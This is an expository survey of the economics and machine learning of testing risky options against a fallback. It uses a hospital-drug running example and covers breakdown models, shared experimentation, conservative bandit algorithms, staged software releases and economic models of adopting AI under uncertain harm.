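| 0.50 | 11.9 | 12.2 | 12.4 |
| 0.70 | 14.9 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

The difference between columns is the most the hospital should pay for the rehearsal. It is largest at a belief of 0.355, where a hospital with no further information is undecided between the two drugs. Rehearsing first is worth 1.1 there, more than the standard drug's average payoff for a whole period. Below 0.219 a rehearsal is worth nothing, because the hospital would choose the standard drug whatever the result. At 0.7 it is worth only 0.1, because the hospital would start the new drug anyway and probably keep it.

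Rehearsing during the test is worth less at most beliefs, because it comes too late to stop the hospital from starting a test it should have avoided. It still helps the hospital decide when to give up. If the standard drug yields 1.4, the hospital should go back when its belief falls to 0.231, but if it yields only 0.6, the hospital should keep testing until its belief falls to 0.048. A hospital that starts at 0.5 reaches 0.231 after about three periods without a breakthrough, so it should have rehearsed by then. Knowing that it can rehearse in time also lowers its starting threshold from 0.355 to 0.326.

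Practice may also reduce the cost of going back. If a rehearsal taught the hospital nothing about the standard drug but cut the reversion cost from 2 to 1, the value of testing at a belief of 0.5 would rise from 11.9 to 12.3. The hospital should then be quicker to try the new drug, starting at a belief of 0.304 instead of 0.355, and quicker to abandon it, giving up at 0.141 instead of 0.118.

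## When evidence comes as accidents, or from other people's tests (from 1999)

In the running example, the doctors lose confidence in the new drug while they wait for a success that does not come. Other drugs seem to work from the first day but may occasionally do serious harm. With these drugs, doctors become more confident as long as there is no accident, and a single accident can end the test. A hospital can also learn from accidents and successes elsewhere.

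### Why the main decision is whether to start

*Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) studies a risky option that reveals its quality through failures. Its example is the lithium-ion battery, which aircraft makers wanted because it is lighter than the older nickel–cadmium battery. After lithium-ion batteries were suspected of causing several fires on Boeing's 787, Airbus went back to nickel–cadmium for its A350.

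Suppose the hospital's new drug yields a steady benefit of 1.5 per period, against 1 for the standard drug. A good new drug never does harm, but a bad one causes breakdowns at an average rate of 0.4 per period, and each breakdown reduces the benefit by 5. A bad drug therefore yields 1.5 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.5 per period on average. The first breakdown proves that the drug is bad, and the hospital then returns to the standard drug permanently.

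Let q be the probability that the new drug is bad, which is one minus the hospital's belief. A good drug is worth 1.5/0.1 = 15. A bad one yields 1.5 per period until the first breakdown, which is worth 1.5/(0.1 + 0.4) = 3. The hospital then loses 5 and returns to a fallback worth 10. Because the breakdown comes later, discounting multiplies this part by 0.4/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.8, so a bad drug is worth 3 + 0.8 × (10 − 5) = 7 in total. The hospital should start if

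15·(1 − q) + 7·q > 10

which means that q must be below 0.625. Write a for the new drug's steady payoff, L for the cost of a breakdown and λ for the rate of breakdowns if the drug is bad. The highest tolerable probability that the drug is bad is then

(a − s)·(r + λ) / (λ·(a − s + r·L))

If the hospital could never go back, it would compare average payoffs only, and the limit would be (a − s) / (λ·L).

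| Cost of each breakdown | Highest tolerable q, free return | Highest tolerable q, no return |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.114 | 0.025 |

When a breakdown causes a loss of 5, a hospital that can switch back should try the new drug even if the drug is more likely to be bad than good. If it was right to start, it need not consider stopping until something goes wrong, because each quiet period gives it more reason to continue. If q, the probability that the drug is bad, starts at 0.5, it falls to 0.40 after one quiet period and to 0.12 after five.

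One last moment of testing could be worthwhile when evidence comes as breakthroughs, because it might produce a success. But when evidence comes as breakdowns, a brief test followed by a return to the fallback only exposes patients to harm, because the benefit comes from using a good drug for a long time afterwards. If q is 0.5, an open-ended test is worth 11, or 1 more than the fallback. If the hospital had decided in advance to go back after a fixed time even if nothing went wrong, the test would have to last about nine periods to break even.

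In reality, good drugs sometimes cause harm too. Keller and Rady show that the hospital should still use a threshold, but they have no simple formula for it. Suppose a good drug causes breakdowns at a rate of 0.05 per period, each again costing 5. The highest tolerable q is then between 0.36 and 0.45 (original calculation). A hospital that starts with q at 0.05 and has an early breakdown should raise q to about 0.30 and continue. A second breakdown straight afterwards would raise q to 0.77, and the hospital should stop.

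### What a fallback cannot protect against

The hospital can return to the standard drug only after the first breakdown has done harm. If it kept using a bad drug forever, the discounted number of breakdowns would be λ/r, or 4. If it stops at the first, the number is λ/(r + λ), or 0.8. The fallback prevents four-fifths of the harm from a bad drug and can raise the tolerable risk at most fivefold. When the loss from one breakdown is 5,000, a hospital that can return to the standard drug should start only if the chance that the new drug is bad is below about 1 in 800.

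The fallback also protects less against rare accidents. The next table compares accidents of different sizes, with a bad drug's average harm fixed at 2 per period.

| Breakdowns per period if bad | Cost of each | Highest tolerable q, free return | Highest tolerable q, no return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| 0.04 | 50 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 0.004 | 500 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

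If a bad drug causes small, frequent breakdowns, the hospital soon finds out and has lost little. If the breakdowns are large and rare, the hospital will use the bad drug for 250 periods on average before the first one, so being able to go back is worth almost nothing. A clean record is also weak evidence that the drug is good, since ten periods without a breakdown lower q only from 0.30 to 0.29 in the last row.

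The hospital pays the cost of going back only after a breakdown, so this cost has the same effect as making breakdowns more expensive. When a breakdown costs 5, adding a cost of 2 for going back lowers the limit from 0.625 to 0.52. When a breakdown costs 50, the same addition lowers the limit only from 0.114 to 0.110, so a hospital facing expensive breakdowns gains little by making it cheaper to go back. It would gain more by learning about the danger without having a breakdown itself.

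These limits count only the losses that the hospital takes into account, and would be stricter if it also counted harm to outsiders.

### Two hospitals that share their results

Airbus could learn from incidents on Boeing's aircraft. In 1999, Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris published the first analysis of several testers who watch one another. Keller and colleagues worked out a simpler version in which evidence comes as breakthroughs.

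Return to the running example and suppose that a second hospital faces the same choice. The new drug is either good in both hospitals or bad in both, and each sees the other's results at once. If they cooperate, a breakthrough in either is worth 10 to each of them, so the gain from testing doubles while the cost stays the same. They should stop when

1 − 2p = 0.4·p·20

which gives p = 0.10, compared with 0.167 for one hospital alone. More partners lower the threshold further, and three should stop at 0.071.

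With self-interested hospitals, the belief does not fall that far. Below 0.167, a hospital that tests bears the whole expected loss from testing, and its own share of the benefit is too small to justify it. At somewhat higher beliefs, each would be willing to test alone but would rather let the other do it. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each gives the new drug to all its patients only while the belief is above 0.41. At a belief of 0.4 each gives it to about 85% of patients, at 0.3 to 17% and at 0.25 to 6%. Testing slows so much that the belief never quite reaches 0.167.

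The hospitals can do better by taking turns. Keller and colleagues prove that in the middle range, the two must swap the roles of tester and watcher at least once. The more evenly they share the testing, the faster they learn. If the number of turns is finite, the hospital that takes the last turn stops at 0.167 because the other won't test after it. With endless, ever-shorter turns, there is no last turn, and the two can get close to 0.10, though more slowly than if they cooperated.

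All of these strategies depend only on the current belief. Hoelzemann and Klein describe a later result by Hörner, Klein and Rady, who let each tester respond to how the others have behaved. In the best equilibrium of this kind, everyone tests at full speed until the belief falls to the single tester's threshold. The table gives the total value to each hospital, calculated from Keller and colleagues' formulas.

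| Arrangement, at a belief of 0.4 | Belief at which testing ends | Value to each hospital |
|---|---|---|
| One hospital alone | 0.167 | 11.6 |
| Two hospitals that behave alike and respond only to the belief | 0.167 | 11.7 |
| Two hospitals in the best self-interested equilibrium | 0.167 | 12.1 |
| Two cooperating hospitals | 0.10 | 12.3 |

A partner can therefore be worth 0.7 to a hospital or almost nothing. Most of the loss from free-riding comes from slow testing, since the best self-interested equilibrium recovers most of the gain even though testing still stops at 0.167.

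### When a partner makes a hospital bolder

In Bolton and Harris's model, an "encouragement effect" works against free-riding. A hospital may test even when it is pessimistic enough about the drug that it would have given up if alone, because a good result would bring the other hospital back to testing. According to Keller and Rady's 2010 paper, this requires that the first hospital's test makes others more likely to test later and that their tests are then useful to the first hospital. The second condition fails in the running example, because a hospital that has a breakthrough already knows that the drug is good and has nothing to learn from others' tests.

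Both conditions hold when evidence comes as breakdowns. A period without breakdowns makes both hospitals a little more confident but doesn't settle the question. If the second hospital then starts testing too, the first breakdown may happen there, and the first hospital can return to the safe option without having had one.

With breakdowns that cost 5, a hospital alone should start if q is below 0.625, and two cooperating hospitals should start if it is below 0.75. In Keller and Rady's model, the limit for two self-interested hospitals that behave alike is about 0.675. With breakdowns that cost 50, cooperation raises the limit from 0.114 to 0.19. Free-riding keeps self-interested hospitals below the cooperative limit, but watching each other makes them start sooner than they would alone, even though each would prefer the other to have the accident.

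### Hospitals with unequal fallbacks

In the breakthrough case, if one hospital's standard drug yields 1 and the other's yields 1.5, the first hospital would stop testing at 0.167 on its own and the second at 0.375. The second hospital's threshold is higher because it gives up more by testing and gains only 5 from a breakthrough, instead of 10.

When the two hospitals can see each other's results, the one with the better fallback never tests when its belief is below 0.375, because the other's results can only reduce its need to test. The other hospital continues testing alone for up to 2.7 more periods. At a belief of 0.375, seeing those results raises the first hospital's value from 15 to 16.1 without any of its patients taking part in the test.

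The hospital with the worse fallback still stops earlier than is best for the two hospitals together, because it ignores the 5 that its partner would gain from a breakthrough. If it counted that gain, it would continue to 0.125. Its partner could gain by paying it to continue.

Players may also differ in how well they can test the risky option. In *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric players*, Das, Klein and Schmid (2019) gave two players different technologies for testing it but otherwise the same kind of choice. They found there is always an equilibrium in which the player with the inferior technology follows a simple threshold rule. All the equilibria they studied involve the same total amount of testing, but some are expected to resolve the uncertainty sooner.

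### Permanent exits and hidden results

A hospital can free-ride only if it can return to the new drug after the other hospital has a breakthrough. If giving up the drug is permanent, the hospital has to keep using it to benefit from the other hospital's results.

Suppose both hospitals are already testing, with equal fallbacks and visible results. A hospital that stays one more moment gives up 1 − 2p per period, but it can benefit from a breakthrough at either hospital. By an original calculation, if it expects the other to stay until the belief falls to 0.10, it should do the same. If it expects the other to leave at 0.167, it should leave then too. Permanent exit can therefore lead two self-interested hospitals to test as much as if they cooperated, but this is not guaranteed. A hospital testing alone that cannot return to the new drug still stops at 0.167, because it would never have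 wanted to return.

Sometimes a hospital can see which drug another hospital is using but not how well it works. It then has to guess the results from the other hospital's choices, and a hospital that keeps using the new drug may have had a success or may just be persistent. Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille (2007) and Murto and Välimäki (2011) studied this problem when players who stop testing can't start again. In *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025), Renault, Solan and Vieille let two players switch back and forth between the risky and safe options, and find that hidden results never lead to less testing than visible ones.

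One of their simplest equilibria shows why. Applied to the running example, two hospitals start with a belief of 0.5 that the new drug works, and each tests it for four periods as if it were alone. During that time neither learns anything from the other, because both would use the new drug whatever their results. Then each hospital without a breakthrough goes back to the standard drug, and the other can infer that it had no breakthrough. If neither had one, their belief drops from 0.167 to 0.038. If one keeps using the new drug, the other knows that the drug works and adopts it.

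| Two hospitals, starting at 0.5 | Total periods of testing without a breakthrough | Chance that both abandon a good drug |
|---|---|---|
| Visible results, self-interested | 4.0 | 20% |
| Visible results, cooperating | 5.5 | 11% |
| Hidden results, in this equilibrium | 8.0 | 4% |

Each hospital gets a total value of 13.2 with hidden results, compared with 13.4 if the two cooperate. With visible results, it gets 12.9 if both behave alike and respond only to the belief. Hiding results makes free-riding harder, but a hospital may wait up to four periods to hear about a breakthrough that has already happened.

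This equilibrium requires an odd reaction to surprises, because if one hospital goes back early, the other takes this as a reason to use the new drug for ever. Renault and colleagues therefore also study equilibria in which hospitals assume that anyone who returns to the fallback has had a failure. A hospital may then keep testing partly to hide its failure, because it hopes the other will keep testing too. When the new drug is bad and neither hospital randomises, the number of tests is at least the cooperative number minus two and at most twice the cooperative number. For some starting beliefs, no such equilibrium exists without randomising.

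So secrecy can correct too little testing, but it can also cause too much. Renault and colleagues also cite a 2015 paper by Heidhues, Rady and Strack, in which the players can talk to each other freely. A player who has had a success has no reason to lie about it, and if both players are optimistic enough at the start, they can reach the cooperative amount of testing.

Hidden results would matter less if the evidence came as breakdowns that only a bad drug can cause. A hospital would stop testing the drug only after a breakdown, so its partner could infer a breakdown if the hospital stopped.

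### Do people free-ride on each other's tests?

Hoelzemann and Klein tested the breakthrough model on 100 people at a university in Sydney, in groups of two or three. Each person chose between a safe option that paid 10 per second and a risky one with a 50% chance of being good. A good risky option paid 2,500 at random moments, once every 100 seconds on average, and a bad one paid nothing. People could switch at any time and see the choices and payoffs of everyone in their group. Each group played six games, and each game ended at a random time, after 120 seconds on average.

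In half of the groups, everyone's risky option had the same quality, so each person could learn from the others' results. In the control groups, the computer drew the quality of each person's risky option separately, so other people's results carried no information about one's own option. The researchers used the same random draws in both kinds of group, so luck could not explain the difference between them.

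With these payoffs, one person alone should stop testing when their belief that the risky option is good falls to 0.233. The formula of Keller and colleagues gives a stopping point of 0.164 for two people who cooperate and 0.127 for three. Hoelzemann and Klein instead print 0.103 and 0.054. The next table shows the share of time people used the risky option before they learned it was good or the game ended. The predictions assume that everyone tests until their belief falls to 0.233.

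| Group | Shared quality: observed | Shared quality: predicted | Separate quality: observed | Separate quality: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 59% | 61% | 82% | 82% |
| Three people | 54% | 52% | 84% | 85% |

People tested much less when they could learn from others, but this alone is not evidence of free-riding. When two people test together without success, their belief in the risky option falls twice as fast, so they should stop sooner even if neither free-rides. The control groups came close to the prediction on average, while subjects in most earlier single-player experiments tested too little. Some people in the control groups may still have stopped too early and others too late, because these errors can cancel out in an average.

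Hoelzemann and Klein therefore looked at beliefs just above 0.233, where someone testing alone should continue but someone in a group may be tempted to let the others test. In this range, people tested significantly less when their options shared a quality. They also switched back and forth more and followed a single threshold less often, and groups spent more of the time with exactly one person testing. These differences tended to be larger in groups of two than in groups of three.

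This behaviour looks more like taking turns than like the best self-interested equilibrium, in which everyone would test at full speed and then stop together. That is surprising, because taking turns requires more complicated coordination. Confusion about the game is unlikely to explain it, since the control groups faced the same screens and odds. In an earlier experiment by Boyce, Bruner and McKee, one player had a lower cost of testing, so it was clear who should go first. Hoelzemann and Klein's subjects had no such guide but still earned more on average in groups where they could learn from one another.

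## Limiting losses relative to the fallback (from 2016)

The plan with the highest expected value can still produce losses that a hospital cannot afford. In the running example, a hospital that starts at a belief of 0.5 does best by giving the new drug to every patient for up to four periods. If the drug is bad, the hospital earns nothing during those periods. A hospital that has to pay its bills every month may be unable to risk this, even though the plan is worth 12.7 on average and the fallback 10.

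Since 2016, machine-learning researchers have also asked how a decision-maker can learn about new options without ever falling more than a fixed fraction behind what the fallback, which they call the baseline, would have earned. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) introduces the problem with Zonlex, a fictional company that earns a little from every click on its website. The manager suspects that different content would earn more, but Zonlex needs cash and cannot lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. Ordinary bandit algorithms experiment most at the start, when they have the least data, so the manager is afraid to use one.

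### Saving up for a test

Let μ₀ be the baseline's average payoff per round and α the allowance, which is 0.1 for Zonlex. After every round t, the options used so far must have a total expected payoff of at least

(1 − α)·μ₀·t

Suppose a hospital treats one patient per round, the standard drug yields a benefit of 1, and the new drug may yield nothing. With a 10% allowance, the hospital's total benefit must stay at or above 90% of what the standard drug would have yielded. The hospital cannot try the new drug on the first patient, because a benefit of 0 would be below the limit of 0.9. After nine patients on the standard drug, the total is 9. If the tenth patient gets the new drug and it yields nothing, the total is still 9, which is exactly the limit for ten patients.

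Each baseline round therefore adds 0.1 to a budget, and a completely wasted round subtracts 0.9. With an allowance of 1%, the hospital needs 99 baseline rounds for each exploratory round, and with 50% it needs one.

Each use of the new drug requires fewer baseline rounds as the hospital's results rule out low average yields. If the results show that the drug yields at least 0.5 on average, another use takes at most 0.4 from the budget, which four baseline rounds restore. Once they show an average of at least 0.9, the hospital can use the drug as often as it likes.

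Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, applies this reasoning in every round:

1. For each option, it calculates the range of average payoffs that fit the results so far.
2. It proposes the option whose range has the highest top, which will be one that has done well or one that it has hardly tried.
3. It calculates a pessimistic total. Baseline rounds count at their known value, and all other rounds, including the proposed one, count at the bottom of the option's range.
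4. If this total is at least 90% of what the baseline would have earned by then, it uses the proposed option. Otherwise it uses the baseline.

The algorithm recalculates the whole total each time with its latest ranges, so good results with the new drug also raise the estimated value of earlier rounds in which the hospital used it. This frees budget for more tests.

The algorithm keeps to the limit with a probability that the user chooses in advance, such as 99%. The limit applies to average payoffs, so a hospital that obeys it could still have an unlucky month. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a limit on actual payoffs is generally impossible because, when payoffs are random, even someone who used the best option from the start could fall behind the baseline by chance. An exception is when the baseline always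 gives the same known payoff. For that case, *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) sets a limit on actual payoffs that must hold with certainty. The nine-to-one rule meets such a limit because the hospital has already earned the 9 before it takes the risk.

### What the limit costs

Researchers judge these algorithms by their regret, which is how far the learner falls short of what it would have earned by using the best option from the start. Suppose there are K alternatives to the baseline and n rounds, with average payoffs between 0 and 1. Up to a constant factor, Wu and colleagues prove that the regret of Conservative UCB is no more than

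√(n·K·L) + K·L/(α·μ₀)

where L grows only very slowly with n. The first term is the regret of a standard algorithm with no limit, and the second is the price of the limit.

A simpler method would be to use the baseline until the budget could cover the worst losses a standard algorithm might incur, then switch to that algorithm. This multiplies the first term by 1/(α·μ₀) instead of adding a second one. With a 10% allowance and a baseline that yields 0.5, the guarantee is 20 times worse however long the learner continues. Conservative UCB's extra term matters less over time because the first term grows much faster.

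Wu and colleagues prove that some extra regret is unavoidable. For any algorithm that keeps to the limit, there are problems in which its regret is at least of order K/(α·μ₀). Halving the allowance α doubles this bound. The result holds even if the limit applies only to the final total, so in the worst case, being allowed to fall behind temporarily helps little.

These bounds leave out constant factors and give later payoffs full weight, so the running example gives a better idea of how much is lost. Suppose the hospital can give the new drug to any share of its patients. The drug yields nothing before the first breakthrough, so the largest share within the limit equals the allowance. The table shows original calculations using Keller and colleagues' model, with a starting belief of 0.5.

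| Allowance | Longest test without a breakthrough, in periods | Total value | Loss if the drug is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 4 | 12.7 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 8 | 12.4 | 2.8 |
| 25% | 16 | 12.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 40 | 11.3 | 1.0 |
| 1% | 402 | 10.2 | 0.1 |

The stopping threshold is 0.167 in every row, because testing on a tenth of the patients divides both the loss and the chance of a breakthrough by ten. The limit only slows the test, so the chance of abandoning a good drug also stays at 20%. An allowance of 10% removes about half of the 2.7 the hospital could gain by testing and cuts the loss from a bad drug by 70%. An allowance of 25% removes a quarter of the gain and cuts the loss by 40%.

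The hospital in the table uses its belief about the risky option to decide when to stop. Conservative UCB uses only the results so far and an allowance for losses relative to the fallback, without a starting belief or a discount rate. This is an advantage when nobody can defend a starting belief, but a drawback when a good one is available, because the algorithm doesn't use it.

A hospital with a well-founded belief of 0.05 should not test at all, but the limit allows it to test on 10% of patients. That would lose 0.09 per period on average, while the chance of a breakthrough would be worth only 0.02. A hospital with a belief of 0.9 expects the new drug to yield 1.8, but the same limit keeps 90% of its patients on the standard drug until a breakthrough comes. Its total value is then 13.1, compared with 18.3 for the best plan without a limit.

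### A baseline of uncertain value

The nine-to-one rule works even if the hospital does not know what its standard drug yields, because nine uses of a drug yield 90% of what ten would, whatever the yield of a single use. This uncertainty matters only when the hospital wants to count what the new drug yields.

Suppose the results show that the new drug yields at least 1. If the hospital knows that the standard drug also yields 1, it can use the new drug freely. But if the standard drug might yield as much as 1.4, the hospital has to match 90% of 1.4, or 1.26, and each further use of the new drug takes 0.26 out of the budget. The hospital can reduce this amount by using the standard drug more often and learning what it yields.

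When the baseline's payoff is unknown, Wu and colleagues use a cautious estimate of it in their algorithm. This barely changes their bound, raising one constant from 6 to 7. In their simulations, the version that had to learn the baseline's payoff did only slightly worse than the version that was given it.

Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, reach a similar conclusion for personalised choices, such as which advertisement to show each customer. In their model, the expected reward of a choice depends on its known features, so one customer's response helps predict those of others. The extra loss from keeping to the limit eventually stops growing, because the algorithm has to use the baseline in only a finite number of rounds, however long it runs. This is also true when the baseline's value is unknown, although the bound on the extra loss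 is larger.

They tested the version with a known baseline on simulated problems with 100 possible actions, using the tenth-best action as the baseline. An ordinary algorithm broke the limit in a significant share of the first 1,000 rounds, especially when the allowance was small. Their algorithm never broke the limit, and after using the baseline at first, it gradually caught up with the ordinary algorithm.

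Kazerouni and colleagues also warn that long experience with a baseline may provide little information about other options. A company with millions of records from its current strategy may still know almost nothing about how customers would react to a very different one.

Existing records are more useful if they include a variety of actions. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) estimates the value of an untried policy by giving more weight to past cases in which the learner did what the new policy would have done. A hospital could assess a new dosing plan this way only if some of its patients had already received similar doses. The paper also uses past data to estimate the baseline's value when it is unknown.

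### How often to check

A manager is more likely to review results every few weeks than after every customer. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) lets the learner's performance fall below the limit between checks, as long as using the baseline until the next check could bring it back above the limit.

With a 10% allowance and a check every 100 rounds, a hospital could try the new drug on its first ten patients and give the standard drug to the other 90. It would use the new drug no more often than under the nine-to-one rule, but would get all ten results much sooner. In the running example, a check every 40 periods would let the hospital run its whole four-period test at the start, which would bring the total value back to 12.7. The loss from a bad drug would also return to 3.3, so an infrequent check gives little protection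 to a hospital that cannot survive four bad periods.

The learner needs the schedule of checks in advance, or at least the spacing between them. If checks can come at any time, the learner has to stay within the limit after every round.

The same paper shows that earlier algorithms were more cautious than the limit required. In its simulations, a version of Conservative UCB that knew the true running total, and so did not have to be pessimistic about it, had almost the same regret as an algorithm with no limit. Most of the extra regret therefore came from uncertainty about whether the learner was within the limit. The paper reduces this uncertainty by estimating the total from the payoffs the learner has received. It also lets the learner try the most promising safe option when the earlier algorithm would have returned to the baseline.

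The two changes together cut regret by more than 51% in a simulation with ten options, a 5% allowance and a million rounds. Garcelon and colleagues generated 70 such problems and reported this figure for the one where their method had the smallest advantage. Their mathematical guarantee hardly improved, so the evidence for the gain comes from simulations and a test on a dataset of joke ratings.

### When the baseline cannot repair the damage

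All these methods assume that the learner can safely return to the baseline and get the same payoff as before. In reinforcement learning, the learner's actions also change the situation it faces next. For example, a new antibiotic might make an infection resistant to a hospital's standard drug, so that the hospital does worse with the standard drug than if it had never tried the new one. Garcelon and colleagues point out that an action can look safe based on its immediate payoff but still lead to a situation from which the learner cannot get back within the limit. Using the baseline may then add nothing to the budget.

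Their algorithm takes this into account by comparing the learner's whole expected path with the path the baseline would have followed from the start. But the guarantee assumes that the learner will eventually get from any situation to any other, whatever policy it follows. This allows for damage that takes time to repair but excludes permanent damage, so the method offers no protection when trying the risky option destroys the fallback.

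A limit on the total loss over many rounds can also allow one disastrous round. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) applies the limit to each episode separately. An episode is one complete run of a task, such as a robot's walk from a starting point to a destination. Good results in earlier episodes therefore can't make up for a bad one.

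An algorithm can still explore by mixing the fallback policy with a new one. If a hospital's standard drug has an expected payoff of 1, giving each patient a 10% chance of receiving a new drug keeps every patient's expected payoff at 0.9 or higher, even if the new drug is worthless. If results show that the new drug yields at least 0.5, the hospital can raise the chance to 20% and keep the same minimum. One of the paper's two algorithms chooses at random between whole policies in this way, and the other mixes them at each step of the episode. Both learn almost as fast as an algorithm with no limit on losses. The limit again adds a term to the regret, which gets larger as the permitted loss gets smaller.

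The limit on each episode still applies to an average, so the paper claims too much when it argues that such a limit could stop a robot from damaging itself while it learns to walk. A patient with a 10% chance of receiving a worthless drug has an expected payoff of 0.9, but one patient in ten gets no benefit. A robot could likewise meet the limit on average and fall over in some walks.

### Releasing software in stages

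Technology companies face a similar problem whenever they update a product. Many release the update to a small random group of users, then to larger groups, while everyone else keeps the old version. Apple's App Store offers a fixed seven-day schedule for this. A slow release limits the harm from a faulty update but delays the benefit of a good one.

*Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) proposes a way to set the size of each group automatically. The company chooses a loss budget and the highest acceptable probability of exhausting it. The loss is the difference between how users of the update behave and how they would have behaved with the old version. Nobody can observe the latter, so the method estimates it from users who still have the old version.

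Before each stage, the method looks for the largest group that keeps the probability of exhausting the budget below that stage's share of the risk. It never gives the update to more than half of the users in a stage. If Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on are the acceptable probabilities for the separate stages, and δ is the one for the whole release, they must satisfy

(1 − Δ₁)·(1 − Δ₂)·… ≥ 1 − δ

With ten equal stages and an overall limit of 5%, each stage can have a risk of about 0.5%.

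The following group sizes are original calculations using the paper's formulas and the settings from one of its simulations: 500 users in each stage, a loss budget of 500, and a variance of 10 in individual outcomes. Suppose the update lowers the average outcome by 1 per user, and every group's results show exactly that average loss. The method gives the update to 13 users in the first stage, 140 in the second, 138 in the third and 35 in the fourth. The first group is small because there is no data on the update yet. The group grows once there is some evidence, then shrinks as the loss budget runs down.

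Unlike Conservative UCB, this method needs a prior. Li and colleagues suggest a very vague one if the company has no information. The size of the first group depends on that choice. If the prior standard deviation for each version's average outcome were 1 instead of 10, the first group would have 132 users instead of 13.

The method is designed to expand a release as fast as the loss budget permits, so someone still has to decide when to withdraw the update. In the example, 153 people have used the update after two stages, and their results are 3.6 standard errors worse than those of the other users. This is strong evidence that the update is harmful, yet the method would give it to another 138 people because the budget allows it.

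Li and colleagues simulated 5,000 releases for each of several kinds of outcome, with a 5% limit on the probability of exhausting the budget. When the update's effect stayed constant, about 1.2% of releases exhausted the budget. The figure was similar for outcomes drawn from a bell curve, outcomes with only two possible values, and outcomes with frequent extreme values. But the method failed to control the risk when the update became more harmful at every stage, because it bases each group's size on results from earlier stages.

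They also simulated an update that started out harmful and improved, as it might if engineers fixed faults during the release. It lost 2 per user in the first stage, broke even in the fifth and gained 2 per user by the ninth. If the budget was too small, the release sometimes never reached half of the users, because early losses left too little of it to test the improved version. Holding back part of the budget during the first five stages led to a faster release overall. A company that expects to improve its product may therefore do better by testing less at first.

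There is less evidence from real releases. Li and colleagues simulated individual users from the group averages of a six-stage release at LinkedIn. With a budget of 1,500, a 1% limit on the risk and part of the budget held back, their method produced a schedule roughly like the one LinkedIn's data scientists had chosen without an explicit budget. This shows that the method can give sensible schedules, but it is not evidence that the method would have done better than the data scientists, especially as the researchers could choose the settings afterwards.

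### Late, unequal and rare losses

A loss budget works only if the decision-maker learns of losses in time to act on them. Suppose the harm in the software example takes one stage to appear, and until then the users seem unaffected. The same formulas then give groups of 13, 206, 250 and 74. The true loss reaches 543 in the fourth stage, which exceeds the budget even though the company followed the method at every step.

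The nine-to-one rule is safer in this respect because it assumes that an exploratory round will earn nothing. A hospital that waits months for results can keep counting every unknown outcome as zero. It stays within the limit but learns more slowly.

The decision-maker must also be willing to add losses together across people. Under a budget of 500, a loss of 1 for each of 500 people counts the same as a loss of 500 for one person. Gains for some people can also offset losses to others, so a drug that helps most patients a little and seriously injures a few could stay within the limit. A hospital could set a separate budget for each group of patients, but then each group would have to build up enough of its own budget to cover its tests.

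Rare accidents are harder to deal with. Wu and colleagues assume that no option has a negative average, and the nine-to-one rule depends on zero being the worst possible payoff. The drug that causes breakdowns doesn't meet the rule's condition, because it yields 1.5 in a quiet period but −3.5 in a period with one breakdown that lowers the payoff by 5. To be sure of staying within a 10% limit after one such breakdown, the hospital would need 44 periods on the standard drug before trying the new one for a single period. If the breakdown lowered the payoff by 50, the hospital would need 494.

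The hospital could test sooner by relying on averages, but before the first accident it has little evidence about what the average is. The phased-release method has the same weakness, since it relies on the average and spread of past outcomes. If an update causes a severe failure for one user in 10,000, a first stage with 13 users will almost certainly not reveal it, and the good results will justify a larger second stage.

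## Economic models of adopting AI under uncertain harm (from 2023)

A company can usually withdraw an update that it releases in stages, but an economy that adopts artificial intelligence (AI) may not be able to go back. Much of any harm could also fall on people who never chose to use AI. In 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months, partly to allow time for safety rules. Economists then began to ask whether slowing down a promising technology could ever be right.

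Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, conclude that society should adopt AI gradually, and that faster progress can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. Gans (2024), however, concludes in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that it can be better to adopt AI sooner, because people may discover its harms only by using it.

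### Waiting for evidence that arrives by itself

Acemoglu and Lensman divide the economy into many sectors. Each can use an old technology, which is the fallback, or a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a "disaster". If it does, some sectors can return to the fallback at once and suffer no damage, but others are stuck with the new technology and suffer damage forever. For example, secondary schools might be unable to get rid of language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning.

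In this model, society does not know whether a disaster is coming. If one is, its chance of arriving each year does not depend on how many sectors use the new technology. Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one is coming, as in the breakdown models, but here learning is just as fast in a sector that uses the fallback.

Let F be what a sector produces in a year with the fallback and N what it would produce with the new technology. The discount rate is r, and the two outputs grow at rates g_F and g_N. The damage after a disaster is k times N. The probability that a disaster is coming is μ, its yearly arrival rate if it is coming is λ, and the probability that the sector gets stuck is η. In the simplest case, where the new technology suits all sectors equally well, a sector should use it if

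N − F > μ·λ·η·[F/(r − g_F) + (k − 1)·N/(r − g_N)]

The left side is the gain from a year's use. On the right, μ·λ·η is the yearly chance of a disaster that leaves the sector stuck. The bracket is the stuck sector's loss, which is all the fallback's future output plus the amount by which future damage exceeds the new technology's output. Dividing by r − g gives the present value of a stream that grows at rate g. Acemoglu and Lensman mostly assume k is at least 1, so that every sector would want to leave after a disaster.

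If every sector could return to the old technology, η would be zero, and each should switch as soon as the new technology was more productive. The case for waiting longer therefore depends entirely on the chance that a sector can't return. As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and N pulls ahead of F, so more sectors should switch, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage.

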